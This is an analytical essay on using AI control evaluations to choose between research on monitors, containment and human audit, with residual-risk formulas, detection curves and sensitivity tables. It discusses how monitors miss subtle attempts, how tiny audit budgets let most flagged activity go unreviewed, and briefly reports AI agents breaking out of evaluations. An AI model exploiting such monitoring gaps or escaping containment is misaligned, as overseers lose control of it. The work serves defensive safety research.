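# Using AI control evaluation results to prioritize safety research

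## What the evaluations measure and what a research planner needs to know

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies safeguards for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Much other safety research aims to give models good intentions. Control researchers plan for the case where this fails and an agent works against the people who run it, and they look for ways to get useful work out of such an agent without serious harm. The field's standard test is the control evaluation, which checks whether safeguards prevent harm from an agent that the testers assume is trying to cause it.

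The obvious use of such a test is to decide whether a particular set of safeguards is good enough to deploy. The results might also help a research planner decide whether research on better monitors, tighter containment or cheaper human audit would be most useful. It is unclear whether they can, because the planner needs a different number from the one an evaluation produces.

A control evaluation scores both safety and usefulness. The safety score is often residual risk, the probability that a harmful attempt gets through all the safeguards. The usefulness score measures how much of the agent's legitimate work still gets done with the safeguards in place. Neither score means much alone, since an agent with no access to anything is completely safe but does no work. A residual risk of 10% means that one in ten harmful attempts would succeed, but a control evaluation does not estimate how likely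 the agent is to make an attempt.

For a given set of safeguards, the safety-usefulness frontier is the highest safety attainable at each level of usefulness. An operator who tightens a setting usually moves along the frontier, gaining safety but losing some useful work. Research is valuable when it moves the frontier, so that the operator can have more safety for the same amount of useful work.

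### The safeguards in an everyday case

Suppose a small firm hires a bookkeeper from an agency, and the owner cannot tell whether the bookkeeper is honest. The firm's bank software, which is the monitor, scores every payment for how odd it looks. The bookkeeper can pay only existing suppliers, and never more than £2,000 at a time. These limits are containment. They restrict what the bookkeeper can reach or change, and they work even if nobody is watching. When the software flags a payment, the owner checks it against the invoice, which is human audit. The owner has time to check about ten of the 500 ordinary payments made each week, so the audit budget, the share of ordinary activity that people have time to review, is about 2%.

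The audit budget effectively limits how sensitive the software can be. If the software flags 50 honest payments a week and the owner can check only 10, the owner must either approve the other 40 unread or let the bills pile up. To test this arrangement, the owner could ask an accountant to play a dishonest bookkeeper for a month on a copy of the books. The residual risk is the share of fake payments that would have left the account, and the usefulness is the share of genuine bills that still went out on time.

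An AI agent's monitor is usually another AI model. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one frontier agent typically watches another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. When the monitor detects something, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or bring in a human reviewer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many of these techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

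### Level, marginal gain and research return

A research planner, meaning anyone who decides what safety researchers should work on next, has to distinguish three quantities. The level is how safe a design is now. The marginal gain is how much safer the design becomes if one part of it improves by a stated amount. The research return is how much safer a year of work on that part will probably make the design. A convenient unit is return per team-year, which is the expected fall in residual risk from one more year of work by one research team.

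The best choice for deployment can differ from the best choice for research. Suppose a laboratory wants to run a coding agent and has two equally useful designs. One has tight containment and a modest monitor, with a residual risk of 12%. The other has looser containment and a stronger monitor, with a residual risk of 18%. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The laboratory rightly deploys the first design. From this comparison alone, a research planner might conclude that containment is responsible for the lower risk and assign the next research team to it.

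Now suppose the laboratory also knows how improving each part would affect the tight-containment design, and has a rough idea of how hard each improvement would be.

*Invented figures for a design with 12% residual risk today*

| Part | Improvement | Residual risk afterwards | Marginal gain | Chance that one team delivers it in a year | Return per team-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Misses half as many attempts | 7% | 5 points | 10% | 0.5 points |
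| Containment | Blocks a quarter of the attempts it now lets through | 9% | 3 points | 20% | 0.6 points |
| Human audit | Reviewers get through twice as many cases | 10% | 2 points | 70% | 1.4 points |

Research return is the marginal gain multiplied by the chance of achieving it, which treats each improvement as all-or-nothing, though real research seldom works that way. The monitor has by far the largest marginal gain but the lowest return. The return on human audit is more than twice that of either alternative, even though its marginal gain is the smallest.

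The result depends on the column of chances. If a team's chance of halving the monitor's misses were above 28%, instead of the assumed 10%, the monitor would rank above audit. A control evaluation does not measure that chance, which depends on the researchers and the difficulty of their problem.

A ranking by marginal gain also depends partly on which improvements the planner chose to imagine. Halving the monitor's misses and doubling the reviewers' speed are not obviously steps of the same size. If the planner had assumed that the monitor's misses would fall by only a quarter, the gain from improving the monitor would have been about 2.5 points, less than the gain from containment. The planner can put the improvements on a common scale only by estimating the effort each would take.

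### Who makes the choice, and how

Laboratories have the most direct use for an answer, since they run the agents and own the safeguards. Incidents have driven at least some of their recent decisions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems, and the laboratories responded by quickly tightening security. Some laboratories also fund outside work. In August, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits on the company's platform for safety research on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The announcement listed directions the company finds promising and gave research hypotheses for its choices, but a list of this kind does not estimate how much each direction might achieve.

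Government institutes are closer to the evidence. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices that the institute considers most urgent, based on three years of testing and research. AISI also treats monitorability, the extent to which monitors can catch a given AI system, as a priority research area. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening across AISI's pre-release tests, some faster than the team had expected. This is good evidence of how monitorable agents are and how that is changing, but the institute still has to judge how much a year of research could do to reverse the trend.

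Funders work furthest from the safeguards and may soon have the most money to allocate. The largest in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its call for technical safety research proposals (Open Philanthropy, 2025) included control evaluations in a long list of topics, alongside others such as activation monitoring, robust unlearning and interpretability benchmarks. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving now supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, with a $36 million grant. Stan also reported a projection by the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so. The projected sum covers every cause, but even a small share of it would be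 large for AI safety.

Very few people direct this money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though he spent only twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected the total to pass a billion in 2026. Hazell, who made AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, says grantmakers form their views on which problems matter most by reading, talking to researchers, founders and other grantmakers, and thinking hard about a question for a while. He found a surprising number of important areas that few people had examined at length, and thought even a week of shallow investigation could turn up good opportunities. He also regularly saw plausible proposals fail or wait too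 long because nobody had time to assess them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* likewise warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, which has an interest in recruiting grantmakers.

One response is to pool existing judgement. Lightcone Commons, a platform for philanthropists, lets funders defer to grant evaluators with strong track records. This may well improve decisions, but it doesn't change what the judgement is based on.

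*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists questions that funders discuss among themselves. Chen wrote the list for a strategy summit in October and published it in November, with comments from about five people. The first question is how likely a crash is, meaning a fall of about 80% in the value or revenue of the frontier laboratories within two years. This matters because much of the money for AI safety comes from people whose wealth is in AI. One commenter passed on a model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher; another proposed having AI systems forecast the odds, since they are now better at forecasting than people. The answer would affect how much research funders can pay for, and so how selective they must be among monitors, containment and audit, but it would not help them decide which of these to fund.

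Planners can also count what researchers already work on. In December 2026 Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of four training programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and tagged each with its research themes. Garg thinks of each project as a bet by the mentor who offers it. The counts don't show whether a theme attracts many projects because it is promising or because a newcomer can finish something on it in three months. But they do help a planner estimate one input to the research return, since an extra team probably adds less in a crowded area than in an empty one.

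### Has detection fallen behind?

Ritika Verma, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that although laboratories locked things down quickly after the summer's incidents, detection has not kept pace with what AI can do. This matters, she argues, because nobody can contain or control what they cannot see.

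The argument builds on *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which applied the idea of warning indicators to AI systems that escape their operators' control. The report's scale runs from isolated incidents in deployed systems at level 2 to a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms at level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Early detection matters because intervention is possible at the lower levels and may not be at the highest.

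Verma argues persuasively that containment alone is not enough. If an agent gets past a restriction and nobody notices, nobody repairs the restriction, so better detection makes containment more valuable over time. But she measures detection against the growing capability of the agents, and a lag by that measure shows how good detection is now, not how quickly research could improve it. Detection may have lagged because laboratories neglected it while they worked on sandboxes and permissions, in which case a new team could make quick progress. It may also have lagged because it is hard and getting harder, in which case the same team might achieve little. The weakening that Taylor and colleagues measured is compatible with both explanations. It makes work on monitoring more urgent, but it may also make each year of that work less productive.

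### Why use evaluation results at all

Even so, the main reason to use control evaluations to guide research is that the alternative is expert judgement, and there is little to check that judgement against. Expert judgement has had successes. Hazell's best example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project whose first cohort had five fellows. The project became MATS, which now takes around 100 scholars at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. No control evaluation would have identified this project. But a grantmaker chose to share this success, and Hazell concedes that many of the others he knows of are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders can't easily judge the overall record.

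Experts also disagree about the value of research that is already complete. Braun (2026) began a discussion in *Dan Braun's Shortform* by praising people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. If well-informed people can disagree this much in hindsight, their forecasts for research on monitors or containment should have wide error bars. The dispute over how much of safety research should go to control is no easier to settle.

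Evaluation results are narrower than expert judgement, but other people can check them. Two planners who disagree about whether a better monitor would help can rerun the test with one and measure the residual risk. They may still disagree about whether a team could build that monitor in a year, or whether the test resembles a real deployment. A grantmaker considering a monitoring proposal now has to guess both how much the improvement would help and how likely the applicants are to achieve it. A control evaluation can replace the first guess, at least in the setting the evaluators tested.

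## Modelling how monitoring, containment and audit combine

To find the marginal gain from improving one safeguard, a planner needs a formula that connects each safeguard to residual risk. Engineers in high-risk industries often build event trees for this purpose. According to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, an event tree starts from a single event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. Here the event is an agent's attempt to cause harm, and the tree reduces to one line:

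R = (1 − c)(1 − dh)

*Symbols, with invented baseline figures*

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| c | Share of harmful attempts that containment blocks | 0.5 |
| b | Audit budget | 0.02 |
| δ | The monitor's power to separate harmful from ordinary activity | 2 |
| d | Share of the remaining attempts that the monitor sends to audit | about 0.48, calculated from b and δ |
| h | Chance that the auditor recognises a harmful attempt on seeing it | 0.9 |
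| R | Residual risk | about 0.285, calculated from c, d and h |

The first bracket is the share of attempts that get past containment. The second is the share of those that also get past the monitor and the auditor. This happens if the monitor misses the attempt, with probability 1 − d, or if the monitor flags it and the auditor wrongly clears it, with probability d(1 − h). The two can't both happen to the same attempt, so their probabilities sum to 1 − dh.

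An attempt succeeds only if it gets past the defences in both brackets, so the formula multiplies the brackets. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule for steps that must all succeed before harm occurs. Its full measure of risk has three terms: how often someone sets off a chain of events, how likely the chain is to reach its end, and how much harm results. R corresponds only to the second term.

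### How much the monitor catches

The value of d depends on the audit budget because a more sensitive monitor also flags more ordinary activity, as with the bookkeeper's bank software. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology and medicine, describes this trade-off.

Suppose the monitor gives each piece of activity a suspicion score. Scores for ordinary activity follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for harmful activity follow the same curve shifted to a mean of δ. If δ is 0, the scores can't distinguish harmful activity from ordinary activity. As δ grows, the curves overlap less and the monitor makes fewer mistakes.

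The operator picks a threshold, t, and sends everything that scores above it to audit. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation, from a share back to a score. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. The flags on ordinary activity must fit the audit budget, so 1 − Φ(t) = b, which gives t = −Φ⁻¹(b).
2. A harmful attempt scores above t with probability 1 − Φ(t − δ), which equals Φ(δ − t).
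3. Putting the first result into the second gives d = Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + δ).

Irwin and Hautus (2015) derive the same formula in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, but write d′ instead of δ.

With a budget of 2%, the threshold is about 2.05. The average harmful attempt scores 2, just under the threshold, so the monitor catches slightly fewer than half of harmful attempts (d is about 0.48). Out of 1,000 harmful attempts, containment blocks 500. The monitor sends about 239 of the other 500 to audit and misses 261. The auditor recognises about 215 of the 239 and clears 24 by mistake. In total, about 285 attempts succeed, so the baseline residual risk is 0.285.

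Moving the threshold changes both the share of ordinary activity flagged and the share of harmful attempts caught. Plotting the share caught against the share flagged gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Each of the last three columns below gives four points on one such curve.

*Share of harmful attempts sent to audit, calculated from the formula for invented values of δ*

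| Audit budget | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% | 24% |
| 1% | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| 2% | 15% | 48% | 83% |
| 10% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

Researchers often summarise a whole curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random ordinary one. At δ = 2 the area is 0.92, even though the monitor misses more than half of all attempts at a 2% budget, because most of the area comes from budgets too large for any operator to use. The area can also fall when detection at a particular budget improves. In one exploratory test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a change to a monitor's training lowered the area from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at a 10% budget from 78% to 81%. A similar change aimed at a 5% budget made detection worse, so such changes don't reliably help. Because the area and detection can move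 in opposite directions, a planner should ask for detection at the operator's actual budget.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports its results this way, with false alarms capped at 10%. It avoids the F1 score, another common summary, because F1 depends on the proportion of harmful cases in the test, which is far higher in a benchmark than in real use.

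### Measuring the inputs

A budget of 2% is well above what the largest laboratories review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) infers from OpenAI's public reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the company's internal coding runs went to further review. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, or at most 0.0001% of agent activity. If the monitor's δ were 2, even a budget of 0.01% would catch only about 4% of harmful attempts. Catching 48% at that budget would require a δ of about 3.7. However, these shares reflect how much the companies did review, and they might be able to review more.

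AI reviewers also often filter the flags before a person sees them. The formula holds only if d covers the whole pipeline up to the human auditor, and published figures often cover only part of it. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts that testers write to contain harmful actions), but not how many of those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. GovAI recommends that companies publish this second figure, which is the one needed for d.

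An evaluation can easily overestimate h, because auditors in a test see far more harmful attempts than they would at work. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which people searching X-ray images found a smaller share of the prohibited items when those items were rare. An auditor who has cleared a thousand harmless cases in a row may well be similarly inclined to clear the next one.

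The formula also counts every recognised attempt as stopped, which is true only if the auditor recognises it in time. Laboratories often review transcripts after the agent has acted, when catching an attempt may limit the damage or prevent a repeat but can't undo the first act. Pramod and colleagues therefore also score monitors on timing, and give credit only if the first flag comes after the agent commits to something harmful and before it finishes. Monitors that did well on ordinary measures did much worse on timing for one of the benchmark's two kinds of misuse. If harm is quick and irreversible, d should count only the flags that arrive early enough for someone to act.

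The model also makes the simplifying assumption that the two bell curves have equal widths. Sterchi and colleagues tested this assumption with professional airport screeners, 31 in one experiment and 124 in another. If the widths were equal, converting both axes of the ROC curve with Φ⁻¹ would give a straight line with a slope of 1. The second experiment gave a slope of about 0.5, and several earlier studies had found about 0.6. A likely reason is that some prohibited items are harder to detect than others, which spreads out their scores. Harmful acts by AI agents probably also vary in how hard they are to detect.

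This matters when a planner measures d at one budget and uses the formula to predict it at another. Suppose a monitor catches 48% at a budget of 2%. With equal widths it should catch 76% at 10%, but with a slope of 0.6 it would catch only 66%. The equal-width formula would exaggerate the benefit of a larger audit budget, and therefore the case for research on making audits cheaper. Planners can avoid this error by measuring d at several budgets and fitting the slope.

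### Comparing designs at equal usefulness

The formula for R does not include usefulness, so comparing two designs by residual risk alone tends to favour the one that does less work.

A planner can compare two designs fairly by adjusting them until the agent completes the same share of its legitimate work under both, then comparing their residual risk. If that isn't possible, the planner can state how much usefulness the operator would give up to lower residual risk by one percentage point.

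*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) includes a comparison of two designs. Under one, 1.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent kept 80.6% of its usefulness. Under a more restrictive design, the figures were 0.1% and 69.4%. The paper rightly describes this as a trade-off and does not rank the designs. The stricter design loses about 7.4 points of usefulness for each point by which it lowers attack success, so an operator should choose it only if they value the added safety at least as much as the lost usefulness.

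*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) reports an even larger loss of usefulness. Restricting the tools an agent could use cut catastrophic failures from 4.5% to 0.6%, but task success fell from 84.5% to 60.1%. Some arrangements with these restrictions seemed to add little burden when the only target was a loose safety level, because the burden had shifted to lost work and extra manual effort. Only 35% of the access arrangements could meet a joint target of at most 1% failure and at least 75% usefulness against a stealthy agent.

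Both methods depend on a good measure of usefulness. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) tested five policies, and the two strictest scored 0.60 and 0.68 for prevention. Both had a false-block rate of 6.7%, but the stricter one halved the share of tasks the agent completed, from 13.3% to 6.7%, compared with 35.6% when unrestricted. A planner who looked only at false blocks would overestimate usefulness at the strict end of the frontier and would probably overrate research on tighter containment. A measure that left out reviewers' time would likewise favour audit.

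A broader definition of usefulness can remove its trade-off with safety almost entirely. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) counts it as a gain in usefulness when a safeguard makes an agent safe enough to deploy at all, and concludes that safety and usefulness are mostly not opposed. This makes sense for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent, but a planner comparing safeguards would be counting safety twice, in both the residual risk and the usefulness. In the paper's own example, a defence that rules out a whole class of data theft still reduced task completion, the ordinary measure of usefulness, from 84% to 77%.

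### When the safeguards fail together

The formula can correctly multiply the two brackets even if containment failures are related to monitoring and audit failures. The table defines d as a share of the attempts that containment lets through, so the multiplication is correct if evaluators measure d on exactly those attempts. The same applies to h if evaluators measure it on the harmful attempts that the monitor sends to audit. Independence becomes an assumption when evaluators test each part separately and multiply the results, or when a planner changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

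An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of all attempts are crude and half are subtle. Containment blocks 80% of the crude ones and 20% of the subtle ones. The monitor, tested separately on all attempts, catches 80% of the crude ones and 16% of the subtle ones. The averages match the baseline, at 50% for containment and 48% for the monitor, and auditors still recognise 90% of what they see. Multiplying the averages gives a residual risk of about 0.28. The true figure is 0.37, because most of the attempts that get past containment are subtle, and the monitor catches only 29% of that mix. Subtlety is a common cause of failure for both safeguards.

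Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the general case. If two safeguards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all attempts, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. The first term is the result under independence and the second is the correction for shared failures. The joint share can never exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, and it can't fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1. In the baseline, containment misses 50% of attempts, and monitoring and audit together miss about 57%. If evaluators had measured both figures separately on all attempts, the residual risk could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.50. Independence puts it at 0.285, and the crude and subtle attempts above correspond to a correlation of about 0.35.

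Assuming that safeguards fail independently causes a larger error as the number of safeguards grows. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together in 10% of cases, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often. A monitor's value therefore depends partly on whether it catches the attempts that containment misses, which its average score doesn't measure.

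Correlated failure is a particular worry when several layers are AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap, especially among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. A monitor and an AI reviewer from different model families may still not provide independent checks. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of each model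 mattered more than its family. Judging factual claims is much simpler than spotting a harmful agent, so these figures are only a rough guide to how monitors behave.

Dependence also means that improving one part can weaken another. A better monitor will probably add mostly subtle cases to the audit queue, and auditors may recognise fewer of those, so h could fall as δ rises. A larger audit budget could also lower h if each reviewer has to work faster. The model's four inputs form six pairs that might be linked in this way. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, that the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten for five inputs to 45 for ten. They report that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, but warn that modelling every link can add more uncertainty than it removes.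 A reasonable compromise is to model only the most important common cause. Murray and colleagues do this by adding the cause as a factor that influences several steps, much as the example above split attempts into crude and subtle.

### Routes the model leaves out

The formula describes one route to harm, guarded by one set of safeguards, but a real agent may have several routes. Murray and colleagues calculate the probability that at least one succeeds as 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…, with one bracket for each route. Suppose there is a second route that nobody has modelled, and that it would succeed 10% of the time (also an invented figure). If an agent tried both routes and the outcomes were independent, the chance of harm would be about 0.36, compared with 0.285 for the modelled route alone. Improving the safeguards on the first route could not bring the total below 0.10, and the improvements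 would help even less if the agent switched to the easier route.

Two routes often share a safeguard, such as a monitor that watches both, in which case their outcomes are not independent. Murray and colleagues handle this by calculating the shared step once instead of combining the totals for the separate paths. Risk modellers can also add a "leak" term for paths they have not thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity, and it is also zero in the formula for R.

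Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current risk models may in effect produce lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound is a poor basis for declaring a design safe, but it may be good enough for choosing between improvements. Two models can give very different estimates of risk and still rank improvements the same way, and Jackson and colleagues consider matching rankings more important for many decisions than an accurate estimate. Matching rankings are good evidence only if the models differ in the assumption that is in doubt. If both models multiply separately measured scores, for example, they could produce the same wrong ranking.

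## Finding which component matters most by sensitivity analysis

A planner with a formula for residual risk, R, can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much R changes when each input changes. The quickest versions take a few minutes with a calculator, while more thorough ones need a computer and an honest account of the evaluators' uncertainty. The figures below for the baseline design are calculated from the previous section's invented inputs, so they illustrate the methods and are not evidence about real safeguards.

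### Derivatives

The derivative of R with respect to an input is the rate at which R changes as that input changes and the others stay fixed. For R = (1 − c)(1 − dh), the derivatives are:

- ∂R/∂c = −(1 − dh), or about −0.57
- ∂R/∂d = −(1 − c)h, or −0.45
- ∂R/∂h = −(1 − c)d, or about −0.24

Tighter containment reduces risk only by stopping attempts that monitoring and audit would have let through, which are 57% of all attempts. A monitor that flags more attempts helps only if containment has failed and the auditor recognises what the monitor flagged. A more accurate auditor helps only with attempts that containment fails to stop and the monitor flags.

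The derivative for each safeguard therefore depends on how good the others are. If the monitor flagged every harmful attempt, the derivative for h would rise from 0.24 to 0.5, because auditors would see every attempt that got past containment. The derivative for c would fall from 0.57 to 0.1, because monitoring and audit would stop most attempts that containment missed.

Containment has the largest of the three numbers, but that doesn't show it matters most, because each number gives the effect of a full unit of change. A full unit of c is the difference between blocking nothing and blocking everything, and nobody is choosing between those. For h, which is already at 0.9, only a tenth of a unit remains to be gained. The inputs that researchers would work on directly are even harder to compare. R falls by about 0.18 per unit of δ, the monitor's power to separate harmful from ordinary activity,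 and by about 3.7 per unit of b, the audit budget. The figure for b is by far the largest only because a full unit means going from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything, and R falls by only about 0.037 per percentage point of budget.

One common fix is to measure the percentage fall in R when an input rises by 1% of its current value. The fall is about 1.3% for δ, 1.0% for c, 0.8% for h and 0.3% for b. This puts all the inputs in the same units. However, it ranks auditor accuracy well above audit budget, even though accuracy has almost no room to improve and the budget could grow many times over.

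Derivatives are also accurate only for small changes. If the baseline derivative held throughout, doubling the audit budget from 2% to 4% would cut R by 0.074. The formula gives a cut of only 0.054, because the extra reviews go to activity that the monitor rated less suspicious, where harmful attempts are rarer.

### Plausible steps

For each input, a planner can choose an improvement that researchers might actually achieve and put the new value into the formula, which avoids the problem of units.

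*Effect of one step on each input, calculated from the invented baseline (R = 0.285)*

| Step | Residual risk afterwards | Fall in residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Better monitor: δ from 2 to 2.5 | 0.197 | 0.087 |
| Tighter containment: c from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.228 | 0.057 |
| Larger audit budget: b from 2% to 4% | 0.231 | 0.054 |
| More accurate auditors: h from 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.273 | 0.012 |

The monitor ranks first because the step raises the share of attempts it flags from 48% to 67%. The two audit steps differ widely in value, so treating "human audit" as a single research area would hide a large difference. Research that halves the cost of a review, so that people can afford twice as many, is worth more than four times as much here as research that halves the auditors' mistakes.

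The order still depends on the steps the planner chose. If researchers could raise δ only to 2.3, the monitor would fall behind containment and almost exactly tie with the larger audit budget. The planner can make the comparison less arbitrary by fixing a target and calculating how far each input would have to move to reach it alone. To bring R down to 0.2, the monitor would need a δ of about 2.5, containment would have to block 65% of attempts, or the audit budget would have to grow to nearly 6%. No improvement in auditor accuracy would be enough. The planner must still judge which of these changes is easiest, but specialists in each area can at least assess a concrete goal.

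The table also omits usefulness. Suppose the containment step stops the agent from doing 4% of its legitimate work, and the other steps stop none of it. Let λ be the extra residual risk the operator would accept to keep one more unit of usefulness. The net gain from the containment step is then 0.057 − 0.04λ, which is positive only when λ is below about 1.4.

Few operators would set the price that high, so the step is probably still worth taking. Its rank is much more sensitive to the price, and containment falls behind the larger audit budget at only 0.08. The break-even price also varies greatly between designs, and is only about 0.13 for the stricter design in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*.

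### Ceiling tests

In a ceiling test, the planner makes one component perfect and leaves the others unchanged. This shows the most that research on that component could achieve, without the planner having to choose a step size.

With a perfect monitor, d is 1 and R falls to 0.05. R stays above zero because the auditors still clear one harmful attempt in ten. With perfect auditors, R falls only to 0.26, since auditors can't recognise attempts they never receive.

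The result for auditors is more useful than the one for monitors. Research on auditor accuracy can lower R by at most 0.024, which is less than half the gain from the modest step on containment or audit budget. A planner can therefore set this research aside without forecasting how well it would go. The monitor result is harder to act on. A perfect monitor would be enormously valuable, but nobody knows how to build one, and a planner can infer little from that value about what a year's work towards it would be worth.

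Two other ceilings are almost useless. Perfect containment brings R to zero, but an operator can already achieve that by giving the agent no access to anything, which leaves it unable to do useful work. An unlimited audit budget leaves R at 0.05, the same as a perfect monitor, because in both cases every harmful attempt is sent to audit. The ceiling test therefore can't help a planner choose between better monitors and cheaper audit, which both work by raising d.

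A ceiling is also only as reliable as the figures for the present design, and evaluations can easily overestimate h. If the true value were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the baseline risk would be 0.36 and perfect auditors would lower it by 0.096. That is four times the earlier ceiling, and large enough to make auditor accuracy worth considering again. Before ruling out a component, a planner should repeat the ceiling test with the most pessimistic plausible estimate of how well that component works now.

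### The importance measures of reliability engineering

Engineers have used calculations like these for decades to find weak points in power plants and other complex systems. They call the results importance measures, and a measure that works well for one purpose may work poorly for another. *System Reliability Theory*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand, lists several purposes, including finding the improvements with the greatest effect, relaxing requirements on parts that contribute little, and deciding where to look first when something breaks.

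*Reliability Modeling, Analysis and Prediction of Wireless Mobile Communications* (2018) defines two of the simplest importance measures. Birnbaum importance is the system's reliability with a perfect part minus its reliability with a failed one. Improvement potential is the gain in reliability from replacing the current part with a perfect one, which is the same as a ceiling test.

For c, d and h, Birnbaum importance equals the size of the derivative, because R is linear in each of them. R would be 0.57 with no containment and 0 with perfect containment, so the Birnbaum importance of containment is 0.57. The derivative alone is misleading because it leaves out how much room a part has to improve. Multiplying the Birnbaum importance by the part's present failure rate accounts for this and gives the improvement potential, which for auditors is 0.24 × 0.1, or 0.024.

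Other measures use ratios. In a 1983 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Vesely, Davis and colleagues separated a feature's importance for reducing risk further from its importance for keeping risk at its present level. They recommended setting priorities by the first, which is measured by risk reduction worth, the present risk divided by the risk if the feature worked perfectly. The second is measured by risk achievement worth, which is the risk with the feature failed divided by the present risk.

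Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of a system's failure probability attributable to one part. According to *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024), it is the most common importance measure for fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes.

*Importance measures for the invented baseline*

| Measure | Containment (c) | Monitor (d) | Auditors (h) |
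|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Improvement potential | 0.285 | 0.235 | 0.024 |
| Risk reduction worth | no limit | 5.7 | 1.09 |
| Risk achievement worth | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 100% | 82% | 8% |

The monitor and the auditors have the same risk achievement worth, because if either failed completely, monitoring and audit together would stop nothing and R would rise to 0.5. But their risk reduction worth is very different. Auditor accuracy is a poor target for research because the auditors are already accurate. The design still depends on them, so the table does not support cutting their training to pay for better monitors.

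Rausand notes that authors don't always define these measures consistently, and the choice of definition can change the numbers. In the baseline, 285 of every 1,000 harmful attempts succeed, and the monitor missed 261 of those. A perfect monitor would flag all 261, but auditors would wrongly clear about 26 of them, so the risk would fall by 82%. Planners need this figure, which is the one in the table. Counting all 261 misses would instead put the monitor's share of the risk at 92%.

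The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* explains that nuclear regulators sort a plant's equipment into categories by importance when they can't readily calculate how special requirements for it would change the frequency of accidents. Importance measures are partly a substitute for that calculation, and a planner who can put a specific improvement into the formula for R doesn't need the substitute. They are more useful earlier, when a design has dozens of components and nobody has yet thought about how to improve most of them.

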